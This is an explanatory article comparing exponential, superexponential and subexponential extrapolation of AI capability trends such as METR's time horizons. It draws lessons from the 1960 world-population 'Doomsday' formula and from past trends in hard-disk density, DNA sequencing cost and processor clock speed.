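# Exponential versus superexponential extrapolation of AI capability trends

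## What it means for a doubling time to stay constant, shrink or lengthen

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often extrapolate by fitting a curve to the past values of a quantity that has risen for some years, such as the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, and reading future values off the same curve. Many such quantities multiply instead of gaining a fixed amount each year, so forecasters describe their pace by a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, superexponential if it shrinks and subexponential if it lengthens. This vocabulary is older than the AI debate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* applied it to six technology series whose doubling times had shrunk.

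Forecasters disagree about whether the doubling time of AI capabilities will stay constant, shrink or lengthen. The resulting curves stay close together for the first few doublings, but their forecast dates later differ by years. A researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, who is a main contributor to the best-known trend series, illustrated the difference this can make with one parameter in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which each doubling can be harder or easier than the last. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that can fully replace an AI company's human coders, anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and forecasters have little data for setting it.

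The same author sees a good argument that growth must eventually turn superexponential. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual work that people do, would arguably finish tasks of any length, whereas an exponential curve only ever reaches finite lengths. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, Hilton thought it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit of METR's measurements. Both can be right, because growth could turn superexponential later even if the existing data give little support for it.

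### Three measures and their charts

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with durations supplied by human experts. An AI system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours. The 50% is an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's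 researchers found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying idea. Each model has one capability number, like a chess player's rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. On Epoch AI's published scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162. Because the scale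 has no natural zero, a score of 160 does not represent twice the capability of a score of 80. The index therefore has no meaningful doubling time, and its growth is measured in points per year.

Effective compute measures an input: training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, and a tenfold rise each year means doubling about every 3.6 months.

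Charts of time horizons and effective compute usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. Exponential growth makes a straight line on these charts, and the line's slope gives the number of doublings per year. Superexponential growth curves upward and subexponential growth curves downward. The ECI's scale already works like a logarithmic one, so a straight line on an ECI chart with an ordinary axis also means steady progress.

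### The formulas

With a starting value H0 and a constant doubling time T, the exponential formula is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T).

The quantity passes every finite level sooner or later and is never infinite.

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before, the doublings last T, T(1 − s), T(1 − s)² and so on. This is a geometric series whose first n terms add up to T × (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s. The total approaches T/s as n grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts a toy model of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built in 1985. In this model, AI systems make computers faster and also run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, all the doublings together take four years. T/s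 does not depend on the starting value H0, so a quantity that starts at one hour and a quantity that starts at 16 hours become infinite on the same day if they have the same first doubling time and the same s.

The same curve has a second description, as a rule for the rate of growth:

dH/dt = a × H^(1+e), with a and e above zero.

Suppose a quantity H grows according to dH/dt = a × H^(1+e), with a above zero. If e is zero, growth is proportional to H and the curve is exponential. If e is above zero, the proportional growth rate rises with H, which is called hyperbolic growth. The time to double from any level H is then (1 − 2^(−e))/(a × e × H^e). Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so an e of about 0.15 shortens each doubling time by 10%. The formula for H becomes infinite at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity.

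On a superexponential curve, "doubling time" can mean either how long a doubling would take if today's growth rate held or how long it actually takes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate the difference using an illustrative e of 0.39 for AI systems that improve their own software. If today's growth rate implies a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months and the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months.

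Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), whose solution is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If a quantity starts at 2 units and its exponent doubles every four months, it goes from 2 to 4 in four months, from 4 to 8 in 2.3 months and from 8 to 16 in 1.7. Each doubling time is shorter than the last, but by a smaller proportion each time (41%, then 29%, then 22%), and the sum of the doubling times has no limit. After 40 months the quantity has doubled 1,023 times, so it is absurdly large but still finite. The difference between this curve and a hyperbola may hardly matter for a forecast of the next few years, but it matters a good deal for arguments about whether a singularity is possible.

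Ord bases his case for taking the double exponential seriously on the generation time, which is the time an AI system needs to contribute to a better successor. Training runs, experiments and chip production all take time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite gain, so no singularity occurs, however fast the doubling time falls. Li and colleagues reached a matching result with a deterministic model, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of the curve doubles about every 6.4 months, so the curve is again a double exponential.

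Hyperbolic curves without such delays are still useful, because a formula can fit well over a limited range. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite quantity; the singularity marks a date by which something outside the model must have stopped the curve from holding. The time horizon is a partial exception, because it could become infinite without infinite capability if the length of a human task were no longer an obstacle for an AI.

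Forecasts should distinguish two kinds of subexponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the quantity still grows without limit, but as a power of time (roughly the seventh power), so it falls further and further behind any exponential. An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling. It looks exponential at first, until a limiting term that was negligible at the start comes to dominate. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown. When all the data lie on the early part of the curve, which looks exponential, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

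The names of fitted curves can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares "linear", "exponential" and "hyperbolic" curves, but for METR's horizons it fits them to the logarithm of the horizon. A "linear" fit there means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, an "exponential" fit means that it grows double exponentially, and a "hyperbolic" fit means that it rises faster than any ordinary hyperbola.

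### From 16 hours to a working year

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is a natural starting point for extrapolation. Seven doublings from there give 2,048 hours, or about one working year at the 167 working hours a month that METR uses. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and shows how many months it takes to reach each time horizon.

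| Horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 128 hours | 3 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 2,048 hours | 7 | 28 | 21 | 38 |
| 262,144 hours (about 130 working years) | 14 | 56 | 31 | 112 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 40 | never |

After three doublings, the curves are within about two and a half months of one another, a gap that the timing of a single model release could produce. After seven, they are 17 months apart. Counting from May 2026, when METR posted its warning, the horizon reaches a working year in February 2028 if the doubling time shrinks, September 2028 if it stays constant and July 2029 if it lengthens. After 14 doublings, the curves are almost seven years apart.

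The projection also depends heavily on the choice of 10%. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the trend reaches a working year after 24 months and infinity after 80 months. If each takes 20% less, it reaches them after 16 and 20 months.

### A trend break or continuing acceleration

A trend break is a one-time change in the rate of growth, after which the new rate holds. It is easily mistaken for continuing acceleration, in which every doubling is shorter than the last. For example, one series might have four doublings that take 8, 8, 4 and 4 months, while another has doublings that each take 20% less time than the one before, at 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 months. Both series take about 24 months in total, and the latest doubling takes about four months in each. If these patterns continue, the next seven doublings take 28 months in the series with the break and about 13 in the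 accelerating series, which becomes infinite a little over 16 months from the same starting point.

A jump in level can cause the same confusion. If one new technique raises every later model by a fixed amount, without changing the pace of improvement, a single curve drawn through the whole record will bend upward at the jump.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without this ability. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. On three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, the curve that best predicted later data was a pair of straight lines, one for each type of model, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. This pattern is a trend break, but on any single measure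 several upward-bending curves predicted the later data about as well, so the data do not settle whether progress broke from its earlier trend or accelerated gradually.

Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulated ECI data, but they simulated a single break and note that a real acceleration might be more gradual. Li and colleagues studied gradual acceleration, using a model in which progress arrives as separate improvements at random intervals. Their observer already knows the original pace and how sharply the alternative accelerates. To tell a steady pace from an accelerating one with at most a 5% chance of error either way, the observer needs roughly 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) intervals, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the pace from one improvement to the next.

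If each doubling counts as one improvement, and each interval is on average 10% shorter than the last, the formula gives about fourteen doublings before the trend's shape is clear. By then, more than three quarters of the expected time to the singularity has passed. The intervals in this model are very irregular, and the shape of a smoother series would be clear earlier. But real observers must also estimate the original pace, which takes about 1.6 times as many intervals, according to an unproved calculation by Li and colleagues.

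Forecasters have so few doublings to study that they rely on arguments about causes, mainly three. AI systems that help with AI research could shorten doublings, since each better system would speed up work on the next. Growing investment has so far helped keep doublings short. At the yearly growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, but it would double about every five and a half if investment stopped growing. Diminishing returns could lengthen doublings, because later improvements may take more research and compute than earlier ones did.

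## World population and world output: growth formulas that reached infinity at a date

World population has a long record of superexponential growth with a plausible cause, and a formula fitted to it reached infinity at a date that has already passed. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the formula to two thousand years of population estimates. It became infinite in late 2026, and the paper's full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November.

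### The 1960 formula and its date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, which leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may be an exception because they can communicate. A larger human population can form better coalitions against hunger and other hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population N, which gives the hyperbolic formula

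N(t) = K / (t0 − t)^k,

where t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite.

They searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, dropped those that seemed to be copied from one another, and kept 24. The best fit was K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, with a typical error of about 7% in the population figures. Because k is so close to 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until t0, so the population doubles each time the remaining time falls by about half.

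The choice of day, Friday 13 November, was partly a joke. A margin of 5.5 years either way is too wide to identify a single day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). But the authors defended the mathematics when demographers and mathematicians attacked it, and textbooks cited the equation for decades, usually at face value, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

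The paper also included a kind of backtest. Using the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimate had been settling down, as any fit's estimate will while its trend lasts, but this couldn't show whether the trend would last another 66 years.

### How population left the curve

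The table compares the formula with later estimates. The figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Those for 2024 and 2026 come from the United Nations (2024) and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reports UN projections.

| Year | Formula | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
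| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

For about thirty years after the formula was published, world population was higher than it predicted. SciTechDaily says population fell below the predicted figure around 1993, while the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, still put it above that figure in 1994.

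The growth rate had started falling much earlier, after peaking at 2.3% a year in 1963, and is now about 0.9%, according to Our World in Data. To stay on the formula, population had to grow by about 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it grew by 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The break was therefore visible in growth rates during the 1980s, but not in population totals until about a decade later, because population had started that period above the formula's prediction.

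Population doubling times also stopped shortening. The population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, another 47 to reach four, and about 48 more to reach eight. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so it may never double again.

World population stopped following the curve because fertility fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require a birth rate about half that of 1960, or slightly more than two children per family, and they doubted that this would be easy to arrange. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, but births still outnumber deaths by about two to one, so the population is growing.

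In the 1960s, demographers pointed out that the formula had to fail because a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports. This is the same kind of argument as Ord's minimum generation time for AI systems. It rules out an infinite population but gives little indication of when growth will depart from the formula. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in May 2025, at a population of about 120 billion. Actual growth departed from the formula some sixty years earlier, for a reason unrelated to the length of a pregnancy.

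### Why more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues had offered only a loose reason for the rising growth rate. The economist Kremer derived the rising rate from two assumptions about technology.

The first is the "Malthusian" assumption that technology limits population. Let output be Y = A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person is then A × p^(α − 1). If income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people but no lasting rise in living standards, and population settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)).

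The other assumption is that ideas come from people. Once somebody has invented a plough, everyone can use the design, so the cost of inventing it does not depend on the number of users. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = g × p.

Because population is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times that of technology. Together the two assumptions give

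(dp/dt)/p = c × p, with c = g/(1 − α).

This is the hyperbolic rule of the previous section with e equal to 1. It is easiest to solve by tracking 1/p, which falls by c every year. Because the fall is steady, 1/p reaches zero at a definite date, when the formula gives an infinite population. If technology instead improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially.

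Kremer tested the rule on 37 population estimates going back a million years. In four of five regressions, each extra billion people went with a rise of 0.50 to 0.55 percentage points in the yearly growth rate. The 1960 formula implies 0.55. The fifth regression used 11 evenly spaced dates and gave 1.11, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of dates. For evidence that does not depend on the shape of one global curve, he also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological progress.

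Unlike the 1960 paper, Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration stopped. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, while the fuller model includes a delay because families take time to grow. The delay hardly matters while technology improves slowly, but eventually technology improves faster than population can respond, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, people with more money have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, because education and parents' time become more valuable. Rising incomes therefore eventually slow population growth, which ends the acceleration.

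### One research equation, three kinds of growth

Kremer also considered a more general equation, which he took from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ.

Here ψ measures how much research gains from extra people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next invention. If φ is below 1, technology's percentage growth rate falls over time when population is constant. To match both ancient and modern growth, Kremer arrived at roughly ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, using round figures for modern growth and land's share of output.

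With those values, the kind of growth depends on what happens to the number of people:

- If better technology raises population, as in Kremer's farming societies, growth is hyperbolic even though ideas get harder to find.
- If population grows at a constant rate for other reasons, technology also grows at a constant rate, so growth is exponential.
- If population stops growing, technology improves only as a power of time (about the 5/3 power), so growth is subexponential.

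In the ancient loop, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. When fertility fell, higher output no longer led to more people. Technology kept improving, but nothing in the equation made it accelerate.

### Later fits gave later dates

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population up to 1998, world output and stock indices. They found that curves with quite different dates matched the data almost equally well. Moving the population singularity from 2030 to 2050 improved the match with recent centuries but worsened it with early ones. When they fitted the date by computer as well, they got 2078 for population, 2067 for the S&P stock index and 2068 for the Dow Jones.

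They considered these dates unreliable and added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. This gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. The narrower range should be treated with caution, because a curve with extra terms will follow past fluctuations more closely whether or not they mean anything. They also fitted the logarithm of output and stock indices, which implies much faster growth than an ordinary hyperbola. They did not expect infinite population either. They interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, which they thought had probably begun when population growth peaked.

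In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modeled world output so that a shock such as a plague or a war can move the economy onto a different path, and a bad century delays all later growth. A least-squares fit would treat such shocks as noise around a fixed curve. Fitted to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a probability distribution over dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman took this as evidence that the economy's long-run path is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

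The dates differ partly because the methods and data differ. Their agreement to within a few decades is not very impressive, though, because any hyperbola that passes through the explosive growth of the 19th and 20th centuries has to become infinite fairly soon afterwards.

### How much the ancient data can support

Johansen and Sornette found that population and output share a singularity date, but the two results are not independent. Their output estimates came from DeLong (1998), who started from Kremer's population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled the gaps before modern statistics with a relation between population growth and income that held from about 1850 to 1950, so much of the ancient output series is calculated from the ancient population series. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from the book project What We Owe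 the Future, found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth, one of which was DeLong's.

The population series also share a source. Kremer took most of his figures before 1920 from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, and the other main long-run source, by Angus Maddison, relies on the same atlas for the years before 1500. Estimates can still differ a lot. For the year 1, Kremer gives 170 million and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million.

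Kremer argued that random errors would make a hyperbolic pattern harder to find. If the atlas underestimates the population at one date, growth to the next date looks too fast, so a low population seems to go with high growth, the opposite of what his theory predicts. He also argued that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, had a different theory in mind when they made their estimates. This is a good answer to the charge that the pattern comes from noise, but it doesn't help to decide whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in a few jumps.

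Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early estimates are too poor to distinguish one long hyperbola from a few distinct regimes, with the Industrial Revolution as a one-off transition between two of them. Hanson had already modelled the same history as a sequence of exponential modes. The transitions between modes are trend breaks in the sense used in the previous section.

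Kremer's table supports Garfinkel more than his regressions suggest. Population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC, 0.04% in the first millennium AD and 0.11% between 1000 and 1650. Over the whole period, population rose from 50 million to 545 million, so under Kremer's rule its growth rate should have risen about elevenfold, but it hardly changed. After 1650 the rate climbed quickly, to 0.28% in the first century, 0.51% in the next and 0.74% in the one after. Plagues and wars account for some of the earlier stagnation, and the much slower growth before farming fits a general story of acceleration. But the smooth part of the curve covers about three centuries, which include the Industrial Revolution.

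If Garfinkel is right, history gives less reason to expect growth to keep accelerating steadily. Growth could still shift to a new regime, perhaps suddenly and with little warning in the earlier data.

### Whether AI could close the loop again

The blogger Scott Alexander linked the population story to AI in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019; audio version, SSC Podcast, 2019). He argued that the old loop failed because economic growth stopped turning into more people, and that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers. He warned that the essay was very speculative.

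Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year for another decade, for every AI instance running today it will be possible to run more instances than there are people on Earth.

If each doubling of technology leads to σ doublings in the number of researchers, human or artificial, then Kremer's equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(ψσ + φ − 1). Growth is therefore hyperbolic only if ψσ is greater than 1 − φ. With Kremer's values for ψ and φ, σ has to exceed one half. In his farming societies σ was about 3, because nearly all the gains from technology went into feeding more people. In rich countries with falling fertility, it is around zero or negative. AI could raise it again if companies spend the proceeds of better technology on more AI researchers. The threshold of one half is only a rough guide, since Kremer's values describe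 whole economies and AI research may well behave differently. A later section covers estimates for software research.

The analogy is weakest where it treats an AI system as an extra person. An additional person in a farming society could do any job the others did, but an AI system that does only some of a researcher's work leaves the rest to people, and the remaining work can delay the whole project. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) focuses on this kind of substitution. In his model, growth accelerates without limit only if computers and software can readily replace conventional inputs such as labour. An economy on that path should show signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

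His data largely predate today's AI systems, so the signs may have begun to appear since. The data do show that several decades of very rapid progress in computing did not accelerate the wider economy, even though falling prices had long let companies buy computing power cheaply.

A new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has the chips to run it. This removes the delay that broke Kremer's simple model, but not the delays behind Ord's minimum generation time. In Kremer's case, population could keep pace with technology until technology began to improve faster than families could grow. An AI company could reach a similar limit if its software improves every month but a new data centre takes two years to build. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions like these to bend a real hyperbola into an S-curve long before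 its singularity, and they regard the point at which this would happen for AI research as unknown.

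## Hard disks, DNA sequencing and processors: technology trends that sped up and then slowed

World population departed from its growth curve only once, and the early population estimates are poor. Technologies provide more cases and better data. Hard-disk density, DNA sequencing cost and processor clock speed each went through a period of unusually fast progress, and in each case someone extrapolated the fast rate or a more cautious version of it.

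### Hard disks

Engineers measure progress in hard disks by areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. IBM's first drive, in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch.

| Period | Density growth per year | Doubling time | Main technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 1.7 years | early magnetic heads |
| 1971–1991 | about 25% | 3.1 years | the same, maturing |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 60% | 1.5 years | magnetoresistive heads |
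| Late 1990s to about 2003 | about 100% | 1 year | giant-magnetoresistive heads, new disk coatings |
| About 2003–2010 | 30–40% | 2–2.6 years | perpendicular recording |
| 2010–2023 | about 7% | 10 years | perpendicular recording near its limit |

The first three rates come from Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*. The 100% rate comes from Grochowski and Halem (2003), *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, and the 30–40% rate is from IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*. The last rate is calculated from densities of about 500 billion bits per square inch in 2010 (Tom's Hardware) and about 1.2 trillion in 2023 (Computer History Museum, *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*).

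Better read heads drove the acceleration. A magnetoresistive head (1991) contains a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so it can detect the weak fields of very small bits. Giant-magnetoresistive heads (1997) use a much stronger version of the effect. In 2001, manufacturers added a disk coating with two magnetic layers that keep small bits stable. In ten years, these three inventions shortened the doubling time of storage density from three years to one, and in March 2001 White wrote that densities were growing at their "highest rate in history".

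Using IBM data, Grochowski and Halem estimated that hard disk density had risen about 35 million times since 1956, which implies about 70 billion bits per square inch in 2003. Had density kept doubling every year, it would have reached 9 trillion in 2010, 18 times the actual figure, and 73,000 trillion in 2023, about 60,000 times the actual figure. The projection was already too high by 2005, when it gives 280 billion, while Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* put density at 100 billion.

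That article popularised a slower rule, named after Seagate's chief technology officer, Mark Kryder. The Register (2014) summarises it as density more than doubling every two years. Doubling every two years from 2005 would have given 2.3 trillion bits in 2014, when the best disks held 1 trillion, and 51 trillion in 2023, about 43 times the actual figure.

The fast growth in disk density ended because heat can flip very small bits and corrupt the data. Magnetic materials that resist flipping prevent this, but writing to them takes a stronger field, and the materials in the head limit that field. Perpendicular recording, which magnetises the bits at right angles to the disk surface, raised the limit on density by almost a factor of ten. When such disks held about 300 billion bits per square inch, an author writing for the IEEE Magnetics Society expected them to reach a thermal limit near 1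 trillion soon. Density passed that figure in 2014 and grew by only about a fifth in the next nine years.

Engineers already had a successor in mind, heat-assisted recording, which warms each bit for less than a nanosecond so that the head can write on a more stable material. Seagate began working on it in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012, but selected customers didn't receive drives to test until 2022. Seagate now advertises more than 4 terabytes per disk and plans to reach 5, so density may be growing faster again, but the technology came more than a decade too late to maintain the old rate.

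Users noticed only part of this slowdown because drive capacity kept growing. Tom's Hardware reported that capacity doubled from 10 to 20 terabytes between 2016 and 2021 while density stayed near 1.1 trillion bits per square inch. Manufacturers fitted more and slightly larger disks into each drive, partly by filling drives with helium instead of air. This helped for some years, but a drive can hold only so many disks.

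### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. The rates below are calculated from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of NHGRI's series, and from NHGRI figures quoted in Physics Today (2010) and by ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank.

| Period | Cost at the start and end | Fall per year | Halving time |
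|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 42% | 15 months |
| January 2008 – September 2010 | $3 million to under $40,000 | 80% | 5 months |
| September 2010 – 2016 | $40,000 to $1,500 | about 43% | about 15 months |
| 2016 – 2022 | $1,500 to $500 | 17% | almost 4 years |

The steep fall began when NHGRI's sequencing centres changed machines. Until October 2007, they used Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 DNA letters in thin glass tubes. From January 2008, the figures come from next-generation machines, which read far more fragments in parallel. The January 2008 figure therefore already includes part of the gain from the new machines, and the true rate before the change was somewhat lower than 42%.

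A Physics Today report, written while the cost of sequencing a genome was falling rapidly, estimated that it was dropping by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, a genome that cost $40,000 in September 2010 would have cost $400 in September 2012 and four cents in 2016. The actual cost in 2016 was about $1,500, nearly 40,000 times as much, and the 2022 cost was still above the projection for 2012. A speaker whose talk the magazine covered made a much more modest prediction of a $1,000 genome within a couple of years, but on NHGRI's measure even that took more than six years.

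The most likely reason for the slowdown is that a laboratory can replace its old machines only once. Improvements to the new machines kept the cost falling quickly until about 2012, and a later machine brought another drop, but no change after the original switch matched it.

Part of the series also changed meaning in 2008. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the new machines produced shorter fragments, so the institute assumed that they had to read each part of the genome 30 times, compared with six for Sanger sequencing. Its later figures also assume that a reference genome already exists to guide the assembly. The series leaves out most data analysis, which matters more as sequencing gets cheaper. These factors fall far short of explaining a 75-fold fall in under three years, but a new technology often changes both what forecasters want to measure and how it is measured.

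### Processor clock speed

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, doubled about every two years in the 1990s, or 41% a year, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002). Growth was faster, at about 52% a year, from Intel's 60 MHz Pentium of 1993 to the industry roadmap's 1.7 GHz for 2001. It slowed to about 22% a year between 2001 and 2005, when Intel's fastest chip, the Pentium 4 670, ran at 3.8 GHz. Clock speeds have stayed near 4 GHz since then, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025). Exceptions include IBM's 4.7 GHz POWER6 (National Research Council, *The Future of Computing Performance*, 2011).

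Clock speeds grew for two reasons. Smaller transistors switch faster, which gave about a 1.4-fold gain with each generation of chips. Designers also split each instruction into more and shorter steps, known as pipelining, which gave another factor of 1.4. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two pipeline stages, while a late Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues estimated in *CPU DB*, using a database of 790 processors, that processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz without such design changes.

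Pipelining had a foreseeable limit because each step needs time to do some useful work and pass the result on. In 2002, Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, put the practical minimum for a step at about 14 to 16 times the delay of a simple reference circuit, and chips were already getting close.

Dennard scaling had made the other half of the gain cheap. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described how a chip could use smaller transistors without getting hotter. The heat per unit of chip area is roughly proportional to

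V² × f / L,

where V is the voltage, f the clock speed and L the size of the smallest features. If features shrink by a factor of 1.4, and designers lower the voltage by 1.4 and raise the clock speed by 1.4, the heat per area doesn't change.

Chips departed from this rule well before clock speeds stopped rising. Danowitz and colleagues found that from the 80386 to the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, but voltage fell only about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. By the formula, heat per area should then have risen 200-fold. Designers avoided most of this increase, for example by switching off idle parts of the chip, but heat per area still rose 32-fold by 2005. Eventually voltage could hardly fall any further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. From then on, another 1.4-fold shrink with a 1.4-fold faster clock would have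 doubled the heat per area. The fast growth of the 1990s had therefore used up the room for shorter steps and hotter chips.

The industry's forecast is a useful test because the people who made it knew about these problems. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and Kahng's slides on it stated that clock speeds would no longer double with each generation. The roadmap projected that doubling would slow to about once every three years until 2010 and about once every five years after that.

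| Year | Doubling every two years from 2001 | 2001 roadmap | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6.7 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | 38 GHz | 11.5 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2016 | 305 GHz | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |

The simple extrapolation was about 76 times too high for 2016, and the roadmap was about seven times too high. The roadmap allowed for the end of pipelining gains but not enough for the limit on heat.

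*The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) recounts how the chip industry's roadmap group lowered its long-run forecast for growth in processor clock speeds from 17% a year to 8% in 2007, and then to a likely 4%. By 2007, the clock speeds of real products were visibly flattening, but the group worried that forecasting zero growth would hold back innovation that other kinds of chips needed. Because the roadmap was partly a plan for the industry, the group had a reason to keep the forecast above its best guess.

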